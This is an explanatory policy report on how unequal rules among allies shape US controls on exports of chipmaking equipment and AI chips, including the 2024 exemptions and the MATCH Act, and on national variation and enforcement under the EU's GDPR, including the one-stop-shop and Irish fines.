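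The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides item by item which countries are eligible for its licence exception, because a country that has matched the American control on one technology may not have matched it on another. Its first table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), made only Italy and the United Kingdom eligible for certain additive manufacturing equipment. On 17 September the Bureau added Denmark, Finland and Japan for the relevant items. CSIS counted 24 controlled technologies and eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, that had adopted or announced similar controls.

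The incentive is easier access to American technology, much as the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members made access to trade an incentive to join. Russia has no vote, and a country can take part for one technology without accepting the rest. But the eleven are a much smaller group than the Arrangement's 42 members, so a buyer they refuse may still find a supplier among the countries that have not adopted the controls.

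The framework also gives American officials discretion to decide whose controls are equivalent. They need regular contact with other governments to keep those judgements up to date. SIPRI notes that in March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff dealings with foreign governments.

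## Chip export controls: exemptions for allied countries

In September 2024, the United States offered easier access to countries that matched its controls. That December, it took a harsher approach to chipmaking machines, claiming authority over them wherever companies made them. It then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose exports mattered most. Companies there could keep selling to Chinese buyers that American companies could not freely supply. Congress later obtained their sales figures, which offer a rare chance to measure how much business moves when allied governments apply unequal rules.

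### Five companies in three countries

Making a chip takes more than a hundred different pieces of equipment. Some machines lay thin films on a silicon wafer, some print circuit patterns on it with light (lithography), and others etch, clean or inspect it. Five companies make 80 to 85 percent of this equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Three are American (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research), one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron) and one is Dutch (ASML).

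The machines are so specialised that few other companies can compete. ASML buys all its lenses and mirrors from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if that supply ended. ASML's most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Chipmakers also depend on the manufacturers to service the machines after installation.

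A chip plant needs a machine for every step, so one government can hold back a Chinese plant by blocking the sale of a machine that no other country makes. ASML has about 83 percent of the lithography market, and no American company seriously competes with it there. Tokyo Electron, however, competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials in etching and several other steps. If the United States alone bans the sale of an etching machine, the Chinese plant can buy a Japanese one, so the American company loses a sale and the ban does little to hold back the plant.

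### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The first American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages that October. It required licences to send China advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), computers containing them, and certain machines essential for making advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to support production of such chips in China, which affected repairs as well as sales. The Bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended the licence requirements to more types of machine.

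The 2022 rule also covered some chips made abroad with American technology, but it did not cover most Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines. The United States therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own controls. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a consultancy briefing by Mariani, dates their commitments to January 2023. On 31 March, Japan's trade ministry published a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chip-making equipment, according to a law firm's note by Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang.

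The Netherlands had already kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. In late 2023 it also restricted exports to China of ASML's three best "immersion" machines, which use an older kind of light but print through a layer of water to get finer patterns. This was more than a year after the first American rule, and Chinese companies had used part of that time to buy these immersion machines before the Dutch restricted them.

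### The exemption of December 2024

The Bureau found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign machines that relied on American technology. In response, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American licensing requirements to the most advanced foreign machines going anywhere in China or to other countries under an American arms embargo, and to a wider range of foreign equipment going to Chinese companies that the Bureau names.

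The rule can cover a machine that has only a slight link to American technology. Suppose a company in Malaysia builds an etching machine to its own design, with one ordinary chip on the control board. The Bureau presumes that every chip, wherever it comes from, was made with at least one American tool, so that one chip is enough to bring the machine under the rule. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and the Bureau set no minimum share of American content.

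The Bureau's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists the 33 countries whose exporters are largely exempt. They include the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel or Malaysia. The Bureau explained that the listed governments belong to export-control groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and "have the authority to control" the important machines.

A country can have the authority to control exports of a machine without exercising that authority. The 33 countries on the list are exempt whether or not they have adopted equivalent controls. A country outside the list can earn the exemption for the most advanced machines by adopting such controls, and countries seeking the September 2024 licence exception must also have them.

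The exemption is an unusual kind of opt-out, because the countries it covers had never agreed to the American rule. They had an informal understanding with the United States that China should not get the most advanced machines. The exemption left each country to decide how much further to go.

The exemption also depends on where a machine ships from. The American rule covers machines that Dutch and Japanese companies make in countries such as South Korea and Malaysia, which gives a Japanese company a reason to supply its Chinese customers from Japan.

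### What each country still allows

The three governments agree about the most advanced machines and differ about most other things.

| What is restricted | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced machines, anywhere in China | More than three dozen types of machine and component | Similar national controls |
| Machines that suit both older and advanced chips | Restricted for named buyers and advanced plants | Some machines restricted for some buyers |
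| Other equipment for named buyers | Licence needed for anything under American jurisdiction | Mostly unrestricted |
| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants | Americans need a licence | Allowed |

The last row, servicing, may matter as much as the others. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as constant work. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to adjust machines and replace worn parts. They are allowed to do this in China even for machines they could no longer sell there, but American toolmakers are not.

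In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for American licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. None of the applications that the committee reviewed had succeeded. But ASML did not generally need American permission to supply the same two chipmakers from the Netherlands.

### How much business moved?

The five companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and China's share of their revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent. According to committee figures reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025), China provided 44 percent of 2024 revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials. Applied Materials, an American company, thus depended on China as much as its Dutch counterpart ASML did, despite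 the stricter American rules.

Arbitrage should be easier to see in sales to restricted buyers, so the committee looked at Chinese companies that were already on an American restriction list when they bought equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to these buyers fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee concluded that non-American companies were selling billions of dollars of equipment to buyers that American companies had to avoid. It did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

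These figures show a gap in the controls, but they overstate how much business moved from one country to another. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which American companies could not have supplied. Among these five companies, the sales that could have shifted from American to foreign companies in 2024 come to little more than Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion, or about 3 percent of what the five sold in China.

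The American lists also grew. For example, the United States added the memory-chip maker YMTC in December 2022. If a foreign toolmaker sold YMTC the same amount every year, almost none of it would count as sales to a restricted buyer in 2022, but all of it would in 2023. Restricted buyers' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue rose by about half, so more than half of the tripling in sales to these buyers came from selling more to China as a whole.

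The evidence is stronger that purchases moved between Chinese companies. The American lists had grown again by February 2025, and the committee counted everything the toolmakers had sold in 2024 to companies listed by then. These buyers accounted for 20 percent of worldwide revenue at two of the American toolmakers and 19 percent at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The American companies, however, had made most of their sales to this group before the United States listed the buyers.

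From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese companies were replacing the listed ones as buyers. The new companies could legally buy American machines until the United States listed them too, which it did in several cases in December 2024.

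In September 2025 the Bureau tried to close this gap by extending its restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one. The administration later paused that rule under pressure from China's controls on rare earths, according to Mariani. Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would not have covered companies that cooperate without owning each other.

Chinese buyers also switched between machines. After the Dutch restrictions of late 2023, Chinese orders for two of the three restricted immersion machines fell to zero by 2024, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. The buyers were supposedly plants making less advanced chips, but the older model can also make the class of chips that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produces for Huawei, though less efficiently. The rules were more lenient on the older model, a loophole that buyers could use without changing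 country or supplier.

### Stockpiling, older chips and other explanations

Much of the surge would probably have happened even under identical rules. Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, because each round of controls suggested another would follow. The table shows how much of ASML's output went to China.

| Share of ASML's lithography machines sold to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
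| Immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older "dry" machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

These are shares of machines, and China's share of revenue is lower because it cannot buy the most expensive models. The revenue share fell from 36 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025, and was about 20 percent in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news report. The rules stayed unequal throughout, so they cannot easily explain why the surge ended. Stockpiling explains it more easily, because a buyer orders less once it has built up stock. The comparison is imperfect, since China's share also falls when customers elsewhere buy more.

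Demand for older chips is another likely cause. Cars, appliances and factory equipment mostly use chips that the controls were never meant to stop. China's share of ASML's dry machines rose from 36 to 64 percent. None of the three governments had restricted those machines across China, so buying them did not evade a rule, though it may worry the committee.

Weak demand elsewhere played a smaller part. The committee's totals imply that the five companies' sales outside China fell from about $69 billion in 2022 to $59 billion in 2024. If Chinese purchases had stayed level, China's share of their sales would have risen only from 25 to 28 percent. But the fall would have given the toolmakers a stronger reason to welcome Chinese orders.

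American officials also approved many sales to listed buyers. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. The Bureau approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. Part of the gap that Congress blames on allies therefore resulted from American officials' own discretion over licences.

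The controls still seem to have had some effect where the three governments agreed. The committee found that China's capacity to make advanced processors had grown little since 2020. The US government estimated that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though another estimate was 800,000. American companies were expected to install more than 14 million in the United States that year. Unequal rules left China with more chipmaking machines than a common rule would have, but refusing it the best ones still limited its production of advanced chips.

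### Why the exempted countries resist

The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said this in Beijing on 25 November 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute, but 凤凰网 reports the same position, and that it has support from members of the Dutch parliament who fear for ASML and the national economy.

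European governments also worry about retaliation. CSIS reports that they are wary of controls aimed explicitly at China because these could damage trade and investment. China's limits on rare earths, introduced during its dispute with the United States, also hurt European importers. Mariani expects the EU to become less willing to copy American controls that appear to be part of that dispute.

ASML argues that cutting China off would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own machines. This is plausible, since a Chinese plant that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk using an untested local supplier. The committee replies that in 2015, years before the controls, China set targets for making its own lithography machines, and that it has put about $100 billion into its main chip investment fund in three rounds since 2014. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose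 from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023. Most of that period came before the Dutch and Japanese controls, so the figures can't show how much the controls contributed.

The toolmakers have at times played down how much they would lose from a ban. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were excluded from growth, companies would build the plants elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive made a similar point. If they are right, a common ban would reduce the industry's revenue by less than China's share of it. But a ban by one government alone would still hurt its own companies, because foreign competitors could take the Chinese orders.

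### AI chips: tiers, resale and sales to China

The United States has changed its rules on the chips themselves more often. A company in a third country can buy AI chips legally and resell them to China, so a ban on direct sales is not enough. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to many more countries, partly to prevent such resales.

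In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further by sorting countries into three tiers. According to Mariani, the most trusted countries had the freest access, about 120 faced licensing caps, and 25 faced a full embargo. The tiers divided the EU's single market. Export Compliance Daily's *Less US-EU Collaboration Could Mean More Export Control Divergence, Lawyers Say* reports that European lawmakers criticised the rule. In February the European Commission complained that the Bureau had so far declined to discuss changes.

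The Trump administration withdrew the tiers in May 2025. It then turned to licensing sales to China itself, and argued with critics for the next year over two chips from the American designer Nvidia, the H20 and the more powerful H200. By May 2026 it was willing to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, though China had restricted imports to protect its own chipmakers.

The United States made its case to allies harder by offering to sell China advanced chips while asking the Netherlands to give up sales of machines that might one day make them. An American official could answer that machines deserve the stricter rule because a factory keeps producing chips, while a chip wears out. A Dutch minister could still reasonably wonder whether the next deal between Washington and Beijing would come at ASML's expense.

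### A deadline for allies

Congress has tried to replace the unconditional exemption with a conditional one. The main bill is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026.

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials would list the machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in volume at a comparable standard. The list would have to include every immersion lithography machine, among them the NXT:1980i.
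2. They would meanwhile ask each allied country that makes such machines to refuse their sale anywhere in China. Allies would also have to refuse all equipment and servicing to advanced Chinese plants.
3. After 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, the officials would have to certify that every ally had complied or name those that had not.
4. The United States would then apply its own controls to machines from the countries it had named. It could do so directly, or by restricting the American components inside those machines.
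5. An ally that later adopted the controls could get the American ones lifted, and the United States would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

Under an exception in the bill, companies from outside the countries of concern could still buy the machines for their existing plants in China. The whole law would expire after five years.

The House bill's incentive resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. But the Protocol's members had agreed to that ban, while the Netherlands and Japan would have no vote on the American standard or on whether they had met it. The House bill also relies more on compulsion than the Senate's version, which ChinaTalk says puts more emphasis on positive incentives.

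The United States has tried to compel its allies before and failed. In 1982, as ChinaTalk recounts, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and the United States dropped the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act has better prospects, because it follows years of talks and chip machines matter less to European security than gas did. ASML would also find American components hard to replace, which makes the threat stronger than it was in 1982.

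A ban on servicing could hurt Chinese plants quickly, and some experts expect their foreign machines to stop working within a year. But most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese and could stay to work for the plants. Chinese suppliers could also replace some parts. Lithography servicing would be the hardest to replace, so Dutch participation in the ban would matter most.

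The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in ASML sales was at risk. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", a few days after the EU's trade commissioner raised serious concerns about it. Congress may not act until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

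The administration has meanwhile pursued a looser agreement. In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains with Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, lists these nine signatories, including the United States, but Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counts ten. An American official expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

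The signatories promised to better protect AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage if obtained illegally. That wording does not cover ASML's lawful sales to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. A government can therefore sign it without changing any export licences.

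## The GDPR: national clauses and national enforcement

The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, leaves governments far less room than a declaration on AI supply chains. It has applied directly in every member state since 25 May 2018, and companies anywhere in the world must follow it when they offer goods or services to people in the EU. But opening clauses let national parliaments vary parts of the text, and national data protection authorities decide how to investigate companies and how much to fine them. Complaints about "fragmentation" often confuse the two. The opening clauses have mostly caused extra legal work, while differences in enforcement have affected how quickly and how severely the EU acts against the largest technology companies.

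### Why a uniform law has national clauses

The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which set aims for each member state to write into its own law. Those laws differed, so the EU chose a regulation to have a single text. But hospitals, tax offices, newspapers and personnel departments all handle personal data, and member states organise them differently. A rule on monitoring staff, for example, has to fit both countries where unions negotiate such matters and countries where they rarely do. Governments therefore agreed on a common text with several dozen clauses that leave room for national law.

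Some of these opening clauses are compulsory. Every member state must, for instance, set up a supervisory authority and reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Others are optional, including the four in this table.

| Subject | What national law may do | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Children's consent online | Lower the age from 16 to as little as 13 | Looser |
| Health, genetic and biometric data | Add conditions or limits | Stricter |
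| Employment | Set more specific rules, by law or collective agreement | More detailed |
| Research | Exempt researchers from some duties to individuals | Looser |

Below the age of consent, a parent has to agree instead of the child. In their first laws under the GDPR, nine member states kept the default age of 16, and the others chose ages across the whole permitted range.

| Age | Member states |
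|---|---|
| 13 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Malta, Portugal, Sweden |
| 14 | Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Italy, Lithuania, Spain |
| 15 | Czechia, France, Greece, Slovenia |
| 16 | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |

Denmark later raised its age of digital consent to 15. Under these laws, a 14-year-old could consent to data processing alone in Vienna but would need a parent's approval in Munich. A social network can check each user's country as well as age, or it can apply 16 everywhere and lose some users. Checking country by country carries some legal risk because the GDPR does not settle whose age applies when a company in one member state serves a child in another.

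The clause on health, genetic and biometric data lets governments keep stricter national rules. Germany, for example, restricts what employers and insurers may do with genetic tests. A company that runs a medical study in ten countries may have to meet ten sets of national conditions on top of the common ones.

The research clause usually reduces researchers' obligations. A team studying 50,000 patient records might otherwise have to respond to patients who ask to see or correct their data, or who object to its use. National law can lift these duties where they would seriously impair the research, if the researchers take precautions such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. A patient in one country may therefore have a right to see their data while a patient in the same study in another country does not.

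### The court's limit on national variation

The best-known ruling on the limits of national rules under the GDPR concerns the employment clause. In 2020 the German state of Hesse moved school lessons online because of the pandemic. It asked pupils or their parents to consent to the video lessons, but not the teachers. For the teachers, it relied on a state law that let employers use employees' data where the job required it. A council representing the teachers objected, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that law was a valid use of the clause.

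In March 2023, the Court of Justice held in case C-34/21 that a national rule is not "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. The rule needs content of its own, including suitable measures to protect employees' dignity and rights. If it lacks these, national courts must set it aside unless it has another basis in the GDPR, such as the provisions on public tasks. Germany's federal law on employee data used almost the same wording as the Hesse law at issue, so the ruling cast doubt on that law too.

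Human rights treaties have no comparable check, since other members can object to a reservation but can seldom get a court to strike it down. But the EU check is slow. Hesse's rule had been in force for almost five years before the Court ruled, and the case reached the Court only because a group of teachers sued.

### What the differences cost

The European Commission has reviewed the GDPR twice. *Second report on the application of the GDPR* (Mildebrath and Faucheux, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the 2020 review as positive overall but critical of fragmented rules, inconsistent authorities and a lack of resources. The 2020 review recommended bringing national laws closer to the GDPR. In the Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), companies and other organisations were still complaining about differing ages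 of consent, extra conditions for health, genetic and biometric data, and national rules on criminal records.

Many of the same organisations, however, blamed fragmentation mainly on authorities that read identical words differently. The authorities in three member states each took a different view of the legal basis for using personal data in a clinical trial. Others disagreed about whether a company was a "controller", which decides why and how to use data, or a "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf. Some authorities published guidance that contradicted what they had agreed with their colleagues. Companies then had to prepare different documents for different countries. Repealing every opening clause would not solve these problems, because the authorities disagreed about how to interpret the common text.

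Governments were less troubled by differences in national law. *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, found that the margins left to national law "remain beneficial and relevant", especially for public authorities. Each side's view fits its interests, because a company operating in twelve countries has to pay to deal with the differences between their laws and a ministry running one country's hospitals does not. The review also relied heavily on what organisations chose to report, which is useful for finding problems but not for measuring their cost.

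The opening clauses give companies little reason to move. A hospital cannot take its patients to a country with looser rules on health data, and an employer that moves its head office still has workers in the old country. Enforcement gives companies more reason to move, because they can change their main enforcer without giving up any customers.

### How the one-stop-shop works

When a case affects people in several member states, the GDPR gives one authority the lead. This system, the "one-stop-shop", spares companies from dealing with every national authority separately. A complaint from a German user about a company with its main EU office in Dublin would go through these steps:

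1. The user complains to a German authority.
2. The German authority passes the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority.
3. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. Those authorities have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned objection".
5. If the Irish authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority. The Board consists of the heads of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor.
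6. The Irish authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

The other authorities can therefore outvote the lead, but only after it has produced a draft. Before that, the lead largely controls how widely it investigates, what evidence it collects and how long it takes.

In terms of the earlier ten-country example, the GDPR applies based on where a company sells but is enforced based on where the company is established. A social network that moves to Dublin is still bound by the regulation, but it can replace a German or French lead authority with an Irish one.

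McDonagh's *European Data Protection Board clarifies the one-stop-shop test* explains that a company's EU headquarters counts as its main establishment only if it decides why and how the company uses personal data and has the power to carry out those decisions. If managers in California make them, the one-stop-shop does not apply, and the company has to deal with each national authority. William Fry's *Stricter rules for the GDPR's one stop shop*, a note from an Irish law firm, adds that the company has the burden of proof and that the Board's opinion specifically rules out "forum shopping". These conditions prevent a company from choosing its regulator by opening a nominal office, but it can still choose the Irish regulator by giving its Dublin office real power over these decisions.

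### Ireland, Luxembourg and the largest fines

Many of the biggest technology companies have their main EU offices in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg. The distribution of fines across countries reflects this. By the time of the 2024 review, authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, a total the European Commission broke down by country.

| Authority | Total fines | Share of the total |
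|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €2.8 billion | 67% |
| Luxembourg | €746 million | 18% |
| Italy | €197 million | 5% |
| France | €131 million | 3% |
| All others | about €330 million | 8% |

Luxembourg's total comes almost entirely from one fine, against Amazon in 2021. Germany fined most often, with 2,106 fines, followed by Spain with 1,596. Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for about 85 percent of the money, while most of the routine enforcement took place elsewhere. Ireland's fines would be large even if it were lenient, so its total does not show that it is the strictest enforcer in Europe. It is the lead authority for companies with enormous revenues, and only a lead authority can normally fine a company for cross-border breaches.

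The record on speed and payment of fines is weaker. The Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million on 21 September 2026 over its use of location data. It had opened the inquiry in February 2020, after complaints from consumer organisations dating back to 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The inquiry took six years and seven months, and the decision covers what Google did between May 2018 and February 2020.

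Collecting a fine may take years more. An Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and companies can appeal first. By September 2026 the Irish authority had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026). Companies go to court in other countries too, challenging all 26 decisions that found a breach in Romania and 23 percent of such decisions in the Netherlands. But the fines are much larger in Ireland, so delays there hold up most of the money.

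In 2021, when the Court of Justice confirmed that authorities other than the lead can sometimes take companies to court themselves, a column in The Irish Times said frustration and anger had already been growing for more than a year among several national regulators, some of which had publicly criticised Ireland. Other regulators had a direct interest in how Ireland handled complaints. *Core role of Irish regulator in EU data protection cases highlighted*, a summary of early Irish figures by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that 588 of 969 cross-border complaints came from other member states.

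The Irish authority did some of its work quickly. Its median time for handling a complaint was three months, among the shortest in the EU, where medians ranged from one to twelve months. It settled many complaints amicably, which lowers the median but is little evidence of how it handles major inquiries. Its staff grew by 79 percent between 2020 and 2024, more than any other authority's. Heavy caseloads, complicated products and well-funded opponents could explain much of the delay, even if the authority had no wish to protect the companies.

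France offers a partial comparison. Rules on cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's device, come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, to which the one-stop-shop does not apply. The French authority checked Google's French website in March 2020 and fined the company €100 million that December. The gap between nine months and six and a half years exaggerates the difference between the regulators, because it is much easier to establish whether a website places advertising cookies before asking than how Google uses location data across three products. Still, the French case suggests that an authority can move fast against the same company when it is protecting its own country's users and doesn't need another country's agreement.

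### When other authorities overruled the lead

The Board's disputes make it easier to judge how strict an authority is, as opposed to how fast, because the lead authority and its colleagues looked at the same company, conduct and file in each one. The European Commission counted nine binding decisions in such disputes, and in all of them the Board told the lead authority to change its draft. Eight concerned Irish drafts, and the ninth concerned a French draft on the hotel group Accor. The table gives six cases in which the fine rose.

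| Company and subject | Lead | Fine in the draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, data breach (2020) | Ireland | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | Ireland | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Accor, marketing (2022) | France | €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2022) | Ireland | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, legal basis for advertising (2022) | Ireland | €18–23 million | €180 million |
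| Facebook, transfers to the United States (2023) | Ireland | None | €1.2 billion |

The dates are those of the Board's decisions, and the final fines sometimes followed a few weeks later. In the five cases where the draft included a fine, the final fine was 1.6 to almost 8 times the top of the proposed range.

The authorities disagreed about the law as well as the amounts. In the Facebook and Instagram cases, Ireland had accepted that Meta, which owns both, could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. The Board disagreed, so the final fines covered a breach that Ireland had not found in its draft decisions. In the case on data transfers, Ireland thought an order to stop them was enough, but the Board insisted on a fine as well.

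These nine disputes are not a representative sample of Ireland's work. Lead authorities across Europe had issued around 1,500 draft decisions by November 2023, and fewer than one in a hundred reached the Board, only because other authorities objected and would not back down. German authorities made 101 of the 289 objections, and only 15 percent of theirs ended in consensus. This suggests that Germany was unusually strict or stubborn, as well as that Ireland was lenient. The Accor case also shows that a lead authority can propose a low fine even if its country does not host a technology industry.

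Even so, the disputes include most of the largest cases under the GDPR, and in those the Irish authority repeatedly proposed weaker measures than most of its counterparts thought right. This pattern is much better evidence of a difference in enforcement than total fines are. It also suggests that the safeguard worked, because without the Board, Meta would have faced no fine over its data transfers and far smaller fines over its advertising.

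The Board has more trouble when a lead authority investigates narrowly or slowly. In the advertising cases, it told the Irish authority to open a further investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this, and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025, two years after the fines.

Other authorities can also act alone in urgent cases, for a limited time and on their own territory. Five had done so by the 2024 review. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023. It then asked the Board for a lasting measure, and the Board ordered Ireland to impose a ban across the area where the GDPR applies.

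### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Ireland's record would be regulatory arbitrage only if companies had put their main offices there partly to get more lenient enforcement. Their location alone is weak evidence of that, since Apple has had operations in Cork since 1980 and Google and Facebook chose Dublin in the 2000s. Ireland offered a 12.5 percent corporate tax rate, English-speaking staff and access to the EU market long before the GDPR was drafted.

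Data protection could have played some part even then. *Will the new EU General Data Protection Regulation prevent forum shopping*, a post by a lawyer at the firm Fieldfisher from before the GDPR applied, explains that under the old directive a company whose controlling establishment was in one member state answered only to that state's data protection law. Companies therefore already had an incentive to pick a friendly country, arguably a stronger one than under the GDPR, because the law differed between countries as well as the enforcer. But in the lawyer's experience, tax was normally the overwhelming consideration and data protection hardly ever decided the matter.

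Later surveys suggest the opposite. The Law Society of Ireland's *Legal framework is crucial part of location search for enterprise* (2021) reports on a William Fry survey in which data regulation had replaced the tax rate as the top driver of location decisions since the firm's 2016 study, with the tax rate falling to eighth place. But only 14 percent of participating organisations ranked data-related regulation first, compared with 5 percent for tax, according to William Fry's *Data in the Driving Seat*.

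The survey asked executives what mattered to them, which may differ from what they did. Few would tell a law firm that they wanted a weak regulator, and they also have reasons to play down tax. An executive who ranks data regulation first may want a predictable authority that answers questions, and a strict regulator can do that too. William Fry advises companies that invest in Ireland and benefits if they think the Irish legal system is an attraction.

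Changes in corporate structure are better evidence than opinions because they show what companies did after the GDPR created the one-stop-shop. In January 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million. Google argued that Ireland should have led the case, but the French authority found that Google's Irish company did not make the relevant decisions when the complaints arrived. That month, Google made the Irish company responsible for its European users' data, and the Irish regulator became its lead authority.

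TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, put an Irish company in charge of European users' data in July 2020, while the Dutch authority was investigating how the app treated children. The Dutch authority kept only the part of the case about a breach that had already ended, in which TikTok gave Dutch children a privacy statement in English. It passed the rest to Ireland. In February 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar change during an Italian investigation, and Italy's authority later also sent its file to Ireland.

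These companies changed their enforcer by changing which office took decisions, in two cases while another country was investigating them. Their motives are less clear. Under the one-stop-shop, a company without a main establishment in a member state faces all of the authorities at once, so it has a reason to set one up, and a company that already has staff in Dublin would naturally put it there. If TikTok was looking for leniency, it did not get it from Ireland, which fined it €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025. The second decision also ordered TikTok to stop sending European data to China, but by June 2026 the Irish authority was reconsidering that ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

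There is therefore weak evidence that lenient enforcement drew companies to Ireland, though the Board's disputes strongly support the claim that enforcement differed between countries. Lenient enforcement can do harm even if it attracts no companies. If tax and talent bring most of an industry to one country, that country's regulator oversees it, and people in all the other countries depend on how quickly that regulator acts.

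### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to repair the procedure while leaving cases with the lead authorities, though it later chose central enforcement by the Commission for the most general AI models. The Commission proposed a regulation on cross-border GDPR cases in July 2023, the legislators agreed on it in June 2025, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 as Regulation 2025/2518, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. It will cover complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, according to *Cross border processing complaints* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

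*Laying Down Additional Procedural Rules on the Enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2025) gives other authorities an earlier view of cases they used to see too late. Within three months of confirming its role, the lead authority must send them a summary of the facts, the provisions it means to investigate and, where it can, the likely remedies. They have four weeks to comment. If they still disagree about the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Other authorities can therefore challenge a narrow investigation in its first months.

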